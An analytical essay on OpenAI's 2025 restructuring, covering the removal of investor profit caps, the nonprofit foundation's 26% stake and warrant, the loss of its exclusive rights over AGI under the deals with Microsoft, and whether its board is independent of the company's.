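Ebrahim's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties*, published in Business Standard, gives Microsoft's cap as 100 times its investment. That is probably a mistake, because OpenAI said that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that later investors would have different caps (Fortune, 2019). In 2021 Altman said the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investments, according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, set a target of $92 billion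 from its early investments of about $13 billion, or about seven times the money, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). A target is not necessarily a cap, but the figure fits Altman's remark.

OpenAI reportedly loosened the caps in 2023. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* mentioned a rule change under which the 100-times cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compounded, the cap would reach 249 times the investment after five increases and 619 times after ten. An investment growing by less than 20% a year would fall further behind its cap each year. It is unclear whether the rule also covered the lower caps. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the change when *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* appeared.

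By May 2025 some investors may have had no cap. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Will Get A Bit More Normal*, wrote that "until recently" OpenAI had capped every investor's cash flows. He may have been referring to the $6.6 billion round of late 2024. Business Standard explained that this money would turn into debt unless OpenAI became a more traditional company with no profit cap on its shares. So months before Altman explained why the caps no longer made sense, OpenAI had given itself a strong financial reason to remove them.

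### Altman's reason for dropping them

Altman's reason for dropping the caps was that they suited a world with one dominant AGI effort, and there were now many AGI companies. The argument has some merit, because competition lowers the profits any one company can expect, which would make the nonprofit's right to the excess worth less. As Obsolete pointed out, the same argument would also justify paying the nonprofit less for giving up that right.

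Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, had objected that investors would not fight caps they never expected to reach. One possible reply is that investors in young technology companies make much of their money from rare, enormous successes, so even a small chance of hitting a cap lowers what they will pay for a stake. But most of Lovely's argument would still hold. If a small chance of profits above the cap was valuable enough for investors to want it, it was also valuable to the nonprofit, which owned it.

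OpenAI's other reason was that it needed to raise money. Mowshowitz accepted that new investors might insist on uncapped shares, but he saw no reason to lift the caps on existing investments. Microsoft and others had agreed to capped terms when they invested, and giving them the profits above the caps did not bring in new capital. He also thought that investors who had bought in when OpenAI was worth less than $200 billion were unlikely to demand refunds once it was worth $500 billion.

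Luigi Zingales of the University of Chicago, whom Obsolete quoted in October 2025, argued that a cap of 100 times the investment "does not really constrain" fundraising. His argument is convincing for a cap that high, but less so for a cap of seven or eight times on a company whose backers hope for much more.

The better defence is that OpenAI needed existing investors' consent. Microsoft could reportedly block the restructuring, so it could ask to be paid for agreeing to it. Mowshowitz conceded that OpenAI might have had no choice by then, but blamed it for getting into that position. One of his readers thought investors would have abandoned OpenAI if it could not become a normal company, leaving the nonprofit with less than it received.

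### From "large shareholder" to 26%

In its May statement, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would be a large shareholder but did not say how large. Taylor gave the first figure on 11 September 2025, when he wrote that the nonprofit's stake "would exceed $100 billion". He gave no percentage. The company was worth about $500 billion when the restructuring closed the following month, so a $100 billion stake would have been about a fifth of it.

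The nonprofit received a 26% stake at closing, worth about $130 billion. This made it a large shareholder, as OpenAI had promised, though Microsoft held slightly more, with a 27% stake that Fortune (2025) put at around $135 billion.

Lovely had predicted in May that the nonprofit would get tens of billions of dollars in exchange for giving up the profit caps. He later marked this prediction as false, but only because OpenAI's valuation had "skyrocketed". The nonprofit's percentage stake had changed much less than its dollar value. Mowshowitz was discussing whether 25% would be a fair price in 2024, when OpenAI also planned to end the nonprofit's control. OpenAI could say that the nonprofit ended up with about the same share and kept much of its control, though critics could answer that 25% had been too low.

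Mowshowitz also found Microsoft's share odd. OpenAI had written that Microsoft held 32.5% before the effect of recent funding rounds. If that figure excluded the nonprofit's interest, giving the nonprofit 26% should have reduced Microsoft's share to about 24%, but Microsoft got 27%. He suspected that Microsoft had insisted on owning more than the nonprofit. His suspicion depends on a doubtful reading of the 32.5%, which OpenAI gave "on an as-converted basis". That may mean the figure already counted the nonprofit's interest as shares, in which case Microsoft's share could have fallen to 27% simply because OpenAI sold stock to new investors.

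### The warrant

The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. A tenfold rise over that period is equivalent to growth of about 16.6% a year.

OpenAI adds that the further the share price is above the set price when the warrant expires, the more equity the nonprofit gets. One common kind of warrant works this way. Suppose a share costs $100 at closing, and the nonprofit has a warrant for 300 shares at $1,000 each. If the price after 15 years is $1,500, the warrant is worth $500 a share, or $150,000 in total. The company can settle it by giving the nonprofit 100 new shares for no payment. At $2,000 the nonprofit would get 150 shares, and at $1,000 or less it would get none.

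OpenAI has not said how many shares the real warrant covers, what the exact set price is, or whether the nonprofit must pay cash. Its description suggests that only the final share price counts. If the shares rose twelvefold by the tenth year but ended at nine times their starting price, the nonprofit might receive nothing.

The condition requires a tenfold rise in the share price, so if OpenAI Group issues new shares, the value of the whole company must rise more than tenfold. The company was worth about $500 billion at closing. For the share price to rise tenfold, it would have to be worth $5 trillion if it issued no more shares, or $7.5 trillion if it increased the number of shares by half.

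*The Information* reported that the nonprofit could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars at a valuation of $5 trillion, according to Obsolete, which noted that no company had ever been worth that much. This is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's description, because a right to buy shares at ten times the starting price is worth nothing when the share price is exactly that. The nonprofit may be able to buy at a lower price, or it may pay little or nothing for the shares once their price passes the tenfold mark.

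The nonprofit's tax filing for 2025 is the best clue to the warrant's value. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the nonprofit held $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to OpenAI shares on 31 December 2025. Those rights are apparently the warrant, since ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site, described the total as covering equity and warrants. If so, the warrant was worth almost a fifth as much as the nonprofit's equity. Either it covers a great many shares or the people who valued it thought a tenfold rise was fairly likely.

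### Comparing the caps with the shares

In a simple model of what the nonprofit exchanged, let V be all the money OpenAI's business ever yields to its owners, and let K be the total that investors and employees could receive before they all reached their caps. Under the caps, the nonprofit gets V − K, or nothing if V is less than K. With a 26% stake, it gets 0.26V whether or not V exceeds K.

The caps and the shares are worth the same to the nonprofit when V − K = 0.26V, which gives V = K ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35K. The nonprofit gets more from the shares below that value and more from the caps above it.

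Outsiders do not know K. Mowshowitz cites Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion but thought it was too low even when Levine made it, and OpenAI has raised a lot of money since. If every cap had risen by 20% a year, $272 billion would have passed $1 trillion after eight increases. The table uses $1 trillion as a round figure for illustration.

| Total yield (V) | Nonprofit's share under caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
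|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit gave up most of its gains from a huge success in exchange for a gain if OpenAI does only moderately well. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how likely a huge success is. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of yielding $0.5 trillion and a 10% chance of yielding $10 trillion, the nonprofit would receive an average of $900 billion under the caps, against $377 billion from the shares. But under the caps it would get nothing nine times out of ten. The two averages would be equal if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome were about 2%.

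A charity might still prefer the shares, because $1.3 trillion might not let it do ten times as much good as $130 billion. The averages miss this because they count every dollar as equally useful.

The model also leaves out the warrant, and including it would make the new arrangement look better for the nonprofit. But the warrant would have to be very large to close the gap. If OpenAI yielded $5 trillion, the nonprofit would be $2.7 trillion worse off than under the caps, and $500 billion in shares from the warrant would make up less than a fifth of that.

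Timing favours the new arrangement more clearly. Under the caps, the nonprofit had to wait until investors had received their full returns, which could have taken decades. Obsolete reported that OpenAI expected to burn through $115 billion by 2029, so it had no near-term profits to share. The nonprofit can sell ordinary shares much sooner. But fundraising changes both K and the 26%, since new capped investors would have added to K and new shareholders reduce the nonprofit's percentage.

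The table assumes that OpenAI would be equally successful with or without the caps, which Mowshowitz's reader would dispute. In the model, if OpenAI yields $5 trillion without caps, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion. With caps, it would get the same amount from a yield of $2.3 trillion, so the nonprofit gains from removing the caps only if they would have reduced OpenAI's yield by more than half. If the yield without caps is $2 trillion, a reduction of about a quarter would be enough. The reader's argument is therefore quite strong if OpenAI becomes a very large company, and weaker if it becomes by far the largest in history.

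### Whether the exchange was fair

Critics described the restructuring as an enormous transfer from the public to investors. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group called the Midas Project, warned in June 2025 that the public might lose "a slice of the future to which we were previously entitled" (Tech Oversight Project, 2025). After the terms came out in October, his group wrote that OpenAI might be "one of the worst financially performing nonprofits in history". Mowshowitz called the exchange potentially the largest theft in human history.

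The largest numbers in the dispute come from speculation about AGI. Lovely combined the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to the world with Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, and arrived at $30.9 trillion for the company. Under the caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1% of that and the nonprofit the vast majority. With a 26% stake, the nonprofit would get about $8 trillion. Mowshowitz thought this calculation "deeply silly", partly because each extra dollar of profit is worth less as profits grow. He still believed that most of the money OpenAI might make lay in scenarios where its profits exceeded $1 trillion.

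Mowshowitz estimated that the nonprofit had lost more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion, even if its new control rights were as strong as the old ones. These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's $500 billion valuation at the time. If the nonprofit lost $250 billion and received $130 billion, its old claim was worth $380 billion, or 76% of the company. If it lost $500 billion, its old claim was worth more than the whole company. Mowshowitz had at first thought that the valuation excluded the nonprofit's interest, and he corrected the mistake and apologised.

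The estimate makes more sense at the $1 trillion valuation he mentioned for a future stock market listing. With Levine's $272 billion for K and a total yield of $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $728 billion under the caps and $260 billion from its shares, a difference of $468 billion. With a yield of $500 billion, the difference is only $98 billion. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Mowshowitz had also proposed a more modest benchmark, arguing that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with over half the shares. Measured against half, the shortfall at closing was about $120 billion.

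His case rests partly on the premium that buyers usually pay for a stake that lets them run a company. Obsolete reported his view that this premium alone should have entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the shares. The argument would be stronger if the nonprofit had given up control completely, as OpenAI had planned in December 2024. But the nonprofit kept the right to appoint every director, so it should be paid only for the control it lost, and nobody has convincingly valued that.

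OpenAI and the two states relied on professional valuations. OpenAI says independent financial advisers advised the nonprofit's board, which approved the terms unanimously. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the California memorandum contains the board's own assurance that the exchange was fair. Critics had reason to discount advice that OpenAI paid for. Mowshowitz noted in 2024 that OpenAI had hired Goldman Sachs, and wondered whether the bank would argue for the nonprofit.

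The Delaware review is better evidence because its adviser worked for the state and had no obvious reason to favour OpenAI's investors. The Delaware Department of Justice hired the investment bank Moelis & Company as well as independent lawyers, and Jennings listed fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her aims. Her decision not to object suggests that the nonprofit's 26% stake and warrant were within a range that professionals could defend.

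But her announcement includes no valuation and does not explain how Moelis priced the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps. That price depends heavily on the chance of an extreme outcome, which ordinary methods of valuing companies handle badly. The later tax filing gives some support to the critics. If a warrant that pays only after a tenfold rise was worth $26.8 billion, then the chance of very large outcomes made up a good deal of OpenAI's value, and under the caps the nonprofit would have received most of the money in those outcomes.

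The critics are clearly right that the nonprofit gave up most of what it would have received if OpenAI succeeded on a very large scale. Their estimates of how much that was worth are guesses, since the individual caps are still secret. A valuation also could not resolve the objection in Not For Private Gain's April 2025 letter, which opposed selling control at all, arguing that no price would compensate the nonprofit for losing control of a company that might build AGI.

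### The stake in 2026

The March 2026 funding round probably diluted the nonprofit's stake from 26% to about 22.3%, but it did not reduce the stake's value. By OpenAI's figures, investors valued the company at $730 billion before adding their own money, and 26% of that was worth as much as 22.3% of the enlarged company. The stake had gained value since October because the share price had risen by nearly half.

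By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion. It considered this a real benefit of the restructuring, though it objected to losing the profit caps.

A stock market listing could raise the figure again. Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* reports an expected valuation at listing of more than $1 trillion, which would make a 22.3% stake worth over $220 billion before any further dilution. OpenAI was also discussing a possible US government stake with the Trump administration. If the government received new shares for less than they were worth, the nonprofit's stake would fall in value as well as in percentage.

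Nearly all of the nonprofit's wealth is in OpenAI, and the value of that stake could also fall. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) appeared alongside news that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months and that its quarterly performance was almost 20% below internal projections.

### The $25 billion pledge

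When the restructuring closed, OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* promised an initial $25 billion of the nonprofit's new wealth to health and curing diseases, and to "AI resilience", meaning technical work to help society cope with AI's risks. Altman described AI resilience more loosely, as including economic impact and cybersecurity as well as technical safety work.

Mowshowitz thought medical research was a worthy cause but had little to do with making sure AGI goes well. He complained that Altman's version of AI resilience was so broad that it could cover either valuable safety research or ordinary charity that gave away OpenAI's products. OpenAI gave no time frame for spending the $25 billion, which he thought could achieve a lot if spent quickly but much less as an endowment lasting decades.

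The nonprofit's grantmaking started slowly. It had about $14 million on hand at the beginning of 2025 and awarded about $41 million that year to more than 200 organisations. Most of that apparently came from a $40.5 million round of grants from its People-First AI Fund in December. Another $9.5 million followed in June 2026, and a further $50 million was planned for later that year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).

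In March 2026 the nonprofit promised to grant at least $1 billion over the next year for health research and for reducing AI's effects on jobs, the economy and mental health, WTOP reported. It seems to be keeping that promise. ITHome reported in early December that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out hundreds of millions.

That is far more than the $7.6 million the nonprofit gave away in 2024, but only about half a percent of its assets. The law does not require it to spend faster. US private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their investment assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. But Aprill explained in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity despite its new name, and public charities have no such minimum.

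Its wealth is also mostly on paper, as Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* pointed out. To spend $25 billion, the nonprofit will probably have to sell shares, borrow against them or find donors. At the March 2026 valuation, $25 billion is about 2.9% of the company, so selling shares to cover the whole pledge would reduce the nonprofit's stake from 22.3% to about 19.4%. It could do this without losing its power to appoint directors. At the current rate of $1 billion a year, though, the pledge would take 25 years to fulfil, ten years longer than the life of the warrant.

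## Rights over AGI

Until October 2025 the nonprofit had a claim on AGI itself as well as on profits above the caps. Its board would decide when OpenAI had built AGI, and Microsoft's rights would not cover it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI’s six-member board will decide when we’ve attained AGI* quotes OpenAI as saying that AGI was "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". The limit dated from July 2019, when OpenAI announced Microsoft's first investment and wrote that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", according to Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

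### How the exclusion worked

Once the board decided that a system was AGI, Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's earlier models but had no right to that system. The nonprofit managed the LLC, so it could have kept the system for research, given it away, or sold it and spent the proceeds on its mission. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying off investors at their capped return and then running a superintelligence for the benefit of humanity.

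The board may have had less freedom to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI than OpenAI's public description suggested. OpenAI's usual definition of AGI leaves a lot of room for argument, but *The Information* reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement with Microsoft used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would have AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total. If the board had declared AGI before then, Microsoft could have argued that the contract's condition had not been met.

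The financial test also made the exclusion less costly for those early investors, because the exclusion would take effect only when OpenAI had a system that could earn enough to pay them in full.

Critics saw the exclusion as something the nonprofit held for the public, because private investors had no claim on AGI if only a charity could decide what happened to it. Not For Private Gain's May 2025 letter listed AGI as belonging to the nonprofit "for the benefit of humanity".

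OpenAI said publicly that Microsoft's licence excluded AGI, but it did not say that the nonprofit would own AGI, and the LLC's operating agreement was private. But Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI was reserved for the nonprofit to govern. While the nonprofit managed the whole business, it made little practical difference whether it owned the technology or only governed it. This became important when OpenAI proposed to put the business under a separate board.

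OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control did not settle who would own AGI. In April, before the May statement, Page Hedley of Not For Private Gain told AP (2025), "Ultimately, I'm worried about who owns and controls this technology once it's created." After the statement, Hedley said OpenAI had been founded on the idea that the interests of the public and of shareholders might diverge over the "development, ownership or control of the technology", TribLive reported.

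### What Altman wrote about AGI in May 2025

Altman did not mention the exclusion in May, but his letter suggests why he might have thought it outdated. He recalled that many people around OpenAI in its early days wanted only a few trusted people to have AI. OpenAI now thought it could give everyone direct access to AGI, as a more powerful tool than any before it. If millions of people already use AGI as a tool, there may be no obvious moment for a charity to take charge of it, but wide use does not determine who sets the price or keeps the profits.

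Altman also said OpenAI would work out the details with Microsoft and others. The nonprofit's claim on AGI therefore depended partly on talks with the company that would gain the most if that claim ended.

In their 15 May letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the nonprofit would "enjoy access to the PBC's intellectual property and technology". *What OpenAI told California's attorney general* interpreted this to mean that the nonprofit would license the core technology rather than own it. Critics of the May plan wrote in Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose* that they wanted OpenAI to "maintain the public's rights to AGI".

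### The October 2025 agreement with Microsoft

OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft on 28 October, the day the restructuring closed. Three of them replaced the old exclusion:

- If OpenAI declares that it has built AGI, an independent expert panel must verify the declaration.
- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails".
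- Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.

The third term applies to research, which the companies define to include models meant only for internal use but not model architecture, weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or the code for running and fine-tuning models. Microsoft keeps its rights to the excluded items after the panel verifies AGI. If OpenAI released an AGI model in 2028, Microsoft could therefore use and adapt it through 2032, but would lose its right to the secret methods behind it. If OpenAI kept the model for internal use, the model would count as research, and Microsoft's rights to it would end once the panel verified that it was AGI.

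The main change was that Microsoft's rights now end on a fixed date rather than when OpenAI builds AGI. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have had no rights to an AGI built in 2028, while under the new ones it would have them for about four years. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2033, the licence will already have expired.

The panel mostly protected Microsoft. Under the October terms, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue would end with AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI early. The panel could reject a premature declaration, but the companies did not describe any power for it to act if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it. They also did not publish who would sit on the panel, who would choose the members, or what definition of AGI they would use. Computing's *Microsoft takes 27% stake as OpenAI becomes public benefit corporation* reported that the companies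 would set up the panel jointly, but their announcement does not mention this.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, it would have to limit the computing power it used, but the limits were well above what the leading models of the time needed.

Neither the announcement nor California's memorandum reserves AGI for the nonprofit. Unless the Safety and Security Committee objects, OpenAI Group can therefore sell AGI as it sells its other products, and its stockholders can share in the profits.

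### The April 2026 amendment

The October terms lasted six months. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft still said that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for confirming that it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

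Willison took that last phrase to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same. In The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a person familiar with Microsoft's position said of the bargain, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider, which probably cleared the way for a $50 billion arrangement with Amazon that Microsoft had reportedly considered suing over.

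The table shows how the consequences of reaching AGI have changed.

| | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that OpenAI has AGI | The nonprofit's board | OpenAI, with the panel's verification | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| Microsoft's right to use AGI models | None | Through 2032 | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Up to AGI | Up to AGI | Ended |
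| Microsoft's right to research methods | Pre-AGI technology only | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | AGI excluded | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

It is unclear whether the panel still has a role. If the October rule on research methods survives, the panel's decision could still end Microsoft's access to those methods early. But this would matter less than before because OpenAI, according to The Irish Times, said it was winding down transfers of frontier research, except what Microsoft needs to sell its products.

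The April agreement was still in force in late October 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft had received $10 billion from its commercial deals with OpenAI in the three months to September, but did not disclose how much was revenue share and how much was payment for cloud services. The revenue share is reportedly 20%, so on annualised revenue of about $50 billion OpenAI would owe Microsoft roughly $10 billion a year, unless the cap reduced that amount. Under the October 2025 terms, verified AGI would have ended the revenue-share payments, and Altman had said he expected an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

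None of this returned rights over AGI to the nonprofit. In April, OpenAI and Microsoft traded what remained of the AGI exclusion for commercial advantages, and the nonprofit benefits from OpenAI's side of the bargain mainly as a minority shareholder. OpenAI's page on its structure no longer includes the statements that the board would determine when OpenAI had AGI and that Microsoft's licence would not cover it.

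### What the nonprofit received

Paragraph 13 of the California Attorney General's memorandum gives the nonprofit a right to use OpenAI Group's models, tools, advanced research and intellectual property without charge where the nonprofit's mission reasonably requires them. The nonprofit's board settles disputes over this right. The paragraph also lets the nonprofit borrow the company's staff. Jennings had wanted the nonprofit to get fair treatment in "access to OpenAI's technology to advance its mission" as well as in money, according to Delaware News.

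In some ways the nonprofit's right is better than Microsoft's. It is free and has no expiry date, and OpenAI Group cannot end the agreement without the nonprofit's written consent. In 2033, after Microsoft's licence has expired, the nonprofit could still ask for the company's best model to use in medical research.

The nonprofit can use the technology only for its mission, and any arrangement for sharing research or intellectual property must "preserve the value" of that property. If the nonprofit wanted to offer clinics in poor countries free use of an AGI model, it could argue that its mission required this. If OpenAI Group refused, the nonprofit's board would make the final decision on what resources the nonprofit needed. But if the nonprofit wanted to publish the model's weights so that anyone could run them, the company could object that this would destroy their commercial value. The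 memorandum does not make clear whether the nonprofit's board could overrule that objection.

The right of access also does not give the nonprofit an owner's power to keep AGI from others or decide who may buy it. The nonprofit's income from AGI will come through its shares, as it does for other stockholders.

### Was it the public's largest loss?

In his November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Whitmer called the end of the nonprofit's exclusive control over AGI a "poignant loss", because the whole point of OpenAI had been to keep AGI out of the hands of a profit-driven organisation. He found it hard to see how OpenAI could ensure that AGI benefited everyone while licensing it to a company it did not control. He conceded that the nonprofit's safety powers, which continue after AGI, reduced the loss somewhat, and that a PBC's directors could at least consider the mission when deciding how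 to sell AGI.

Wiblin made the best case he could for giving up the exclusive rights, though he did not quite believe it. He argued that OpenAI might need hundreds of billions of dollars, perhaps trillions, and that investors would be unlikely to provide it without a share in the company's most important product. Without that money, OpenAI would fall behind. If the Safety and Security Committee made OpenAI more responsible than its rivals, the public might be better off with a competitive OpenAI that sold AGI for profit than with a principled one that never built it. Wiblin had reservations because he thought OpenAI had not shown itself to be more responsible than Anthropic, and probably not more than Google.

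Whitmer replied that OpenAI had not seemed to have much trouble attracting money or talent under the old terms, though he admitted he did not have the data to settle the question. He also objected that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI was safe and benefited everyone, which did not necessarily require OpenAI to build it first.

OpenAI's May 2025 letter to California weakens Whitmer's point about money. The company's lawyers wrote that many investors had declined to invest and that the investments OpenAI had secured were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". Some of the money Whitmer had in mind therefore came from investors who expected the old terms to end. But the lawyers did not mention the AGI exclusion as a reason for investors' reluctance.

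Microsoft's behaviour partly supports both men. It invested billions of dollars while its licence excluded AGI, so the exclusion did not make OpenAI impossible to fund. But in 2026 it gave up valuable exclusive rights, partly to remove what remained of the clause, so at least one large investor cared a good deal about it. New investors might have cared even more, since an ordinary share in OpenAI would be worth much less if the company's most valuable product were excluded.

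This makes Wiblin's argument a plausible reason to weaken the exclusion, but a less plausible reason to abandon it. OpenAI could have let investors profit from AGI up to an agreed amount and reserved AGI for the nonprofit after that. The reported $100 billion test worked somewhat similarly for the earliest investors. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that investors would have rejected a higher threshold.

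How much the public lost also depends on how AGI arrives. If one company suddenly built a system far more capable than anyone else's, its owners could gain enormous wealth and power, and a charity's right to take charge would be very valuable. If AI improves gradually and many companies sell it, people may get most of the benefit by using it, and it would be hard to say when the charity should step in. Wiblin also doubted that people who lost their jobs to AI should have to rely on cheques from OpenAI's nonprofit, and thought governments would do better to tax the companies and distribute the money.

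Whitmer accepted that losing the exclusive rights would matter less if change was gradual, but he thought a rapid transformation was likely enough that the loss still "stings".

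## Whether the two boards are independent

Outside safety and security, the nonprofit's influence over how OpenAI Group handles AGI depends mostly on the directors it appoints. Its right to appoint them restrains the company only if the nonprofit's board might judge differently from those directors or want something different, and the two boards have mostly the same members.

### Questions from May 2025

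When OpenAI made its promise, Jill Horwitz, a visiting professor of law at Northwestern University, asked how long the nonprofit would keep appointing the company's directors, who they would be, whether the board would be self-perpetuating and whether investors would have a say, Engadget reported.

The October 2025 terms settled the question about investors, who can remove a few directors but cannot choose any. The nonprofit's board seems to be self-perpetuating, because its directors elect their own successors under the bylaws OpenAI filed with California in 2017. They now choose the company's directors as well. The California memorandum does not change this or limit how long anyone may serve.

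Fried (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits*, warned shareholders that "mission" directors may own little or no equity and do not answer to investors. Most of OpenAI's critics instead fear that directors whom no outsider elects will side with the company.

OpenAI also did not say in May whether it would keep a majority of independent directors, as Not For Private Gain noted. "Independent" can mean three things here: that a director is independent of management, with no job at the company, that a director has no financial interest in OpenAI's success, or that the two boards have different members. Paul Nakasone, the retired general on the Safety and Security Committee, has no job at OpenAI, and critics have not pointed to any business ties of his, but he sits on both boards.

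### Independence from management

Paragraph 15 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors may not be employees or managers, and they must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The states obtained this requirement, which Delaware law does not impose on PBCs.

OpenAI easily meets the part about management. Altman is the only director on either board who works for the company, so six of the company's seven directors passed this test when the restructuring closed, and eight of nine did a year later.

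Paragraph 15 applies only to the company's board. Altman told Congress in 2023 that most of the nonprofit's directors were independent, but the memorandum does not require them to be. This makes little difference while nearly the same people sit on both boards. If that changed, the nonprofit could add OpenAI managers to its own board without breaking paragraph 15.

Paragraph 16 also requires OpenAI Group to have three committees made up only of independent directors: audit and risk, pay, and nominations and governance. American stock exchanges generally expect similar committees of listed companies. The rule keeps Altman off all three, including the one that deals with his own pay. The nominations committee can presumably only recommend candidates, since the nonprofit makes the appointments. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the committees existed or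 of who sat on them.

Directors who don't work for a company can still defer to its chief executive. Axios wrote in May 2025 that Altman had the nonprofit's board "much more tightly under his control" than when it dismissed him in 2023, and that almost all of its members had changed since then. Axios did not explain how Altman exercised this control, and turnover alone does not prove that the new directors defer to him. They do know, however, that most of the directors who dismissed him lost their seats.

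### Directors' outside interests

Much of the recent detail on directors' interests comes from the *OpenAI Report Card*, an unsigned website that graded OpenAI in October 2026 on its first year under the new terms. A coalition called EyesOnOpenAI almost certainly wrote it. The site refers to a May 2026 letter to Bonta as its authors' own work, and EyesOnOpenAI wrote to him that month. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition asked him whether the nonprofit's governance guarded against conflicts and provided independent oversight, and the report card's main complaint about the boards concerns the same issues. The site also links to a document in the same online file store as another of the coalition's letters.

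The coalition has more than 50 member organisations, including nonprofits, unions and foundations, according to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), which Bracy wrote with fellow coalition member Orson Aguilar. The coalition has long opposed OpenAI's restructuring, so its grades call for some caution. Its facts about directors' investments are more useful, because it took many of them from documents that came out in Musk's lawsuit.

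The table combines findings from the report card and Not For Private Gain with examples Wiblin gave in his November 2025 interview with Whitmer for 80,000 Hours.

| Director | Outside interest | Connection with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | More than $2 billion in about nine companies, including about $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion; equity in the chip maker Cerebras | Cerebras has a $20 billion contract with OpenAI; Helion has been in talks to sell it electricity |
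| Bret Taylor | Chief executive of the AI company Sierra | Sierra sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's, and is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner" |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora; equity in Cerebras | Quora's Poe service resells OpenAI's models; Cerebras is a supplier |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Investments in energy and electricity | Funds he has overseen expect to gain from the AI boom |
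| David Vélez | Chief executive of the digital bank Nubank | Nubank is a customer |
| Robin Vince | Chief executive of the bank BNY | BNY is a customer |

Cerebras and Helion gain when OpenAI spends more on chips and power, whether or not the spending is good for OpenAI. Sierra and Quora gain when OpenAI releases better models and charges less for them. D'Angelo's position is the most awkward because he also sits on the Safety and Security Committee, and if the committee held back a model for three months, Quora's Poe would have to wait for it too.

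None of this shows that a director acted improperly. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, when Quora already depended partly on OpenAI, and Wiblin pointed out that Poe was still running two years later. He also thought it would be hard to find qualified directors from the technology industry with no exposure to OpenAI, and noted that Altman held no equity in OpenAI itself.

The Cerebras contract is the hardest case to judge. OpenAI signed it about two months after the California memorandum, which calls for "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held equity in Cerebras. The report card calls this part of "a pattern of self-dealing", but whether it was self-dealing depends on what the three men did when OpenAI negotiated and approved the contract. If they disclosed their stakes and left the decision to others, OpenAI handled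 the conflict in the normal way.

The trial did not settle the matter, because the jury rejected Musk's suit as filed too late. EyesOnOpenAI then asked Bonta to investigate the contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office, according to The Sacramento Bee (2026).

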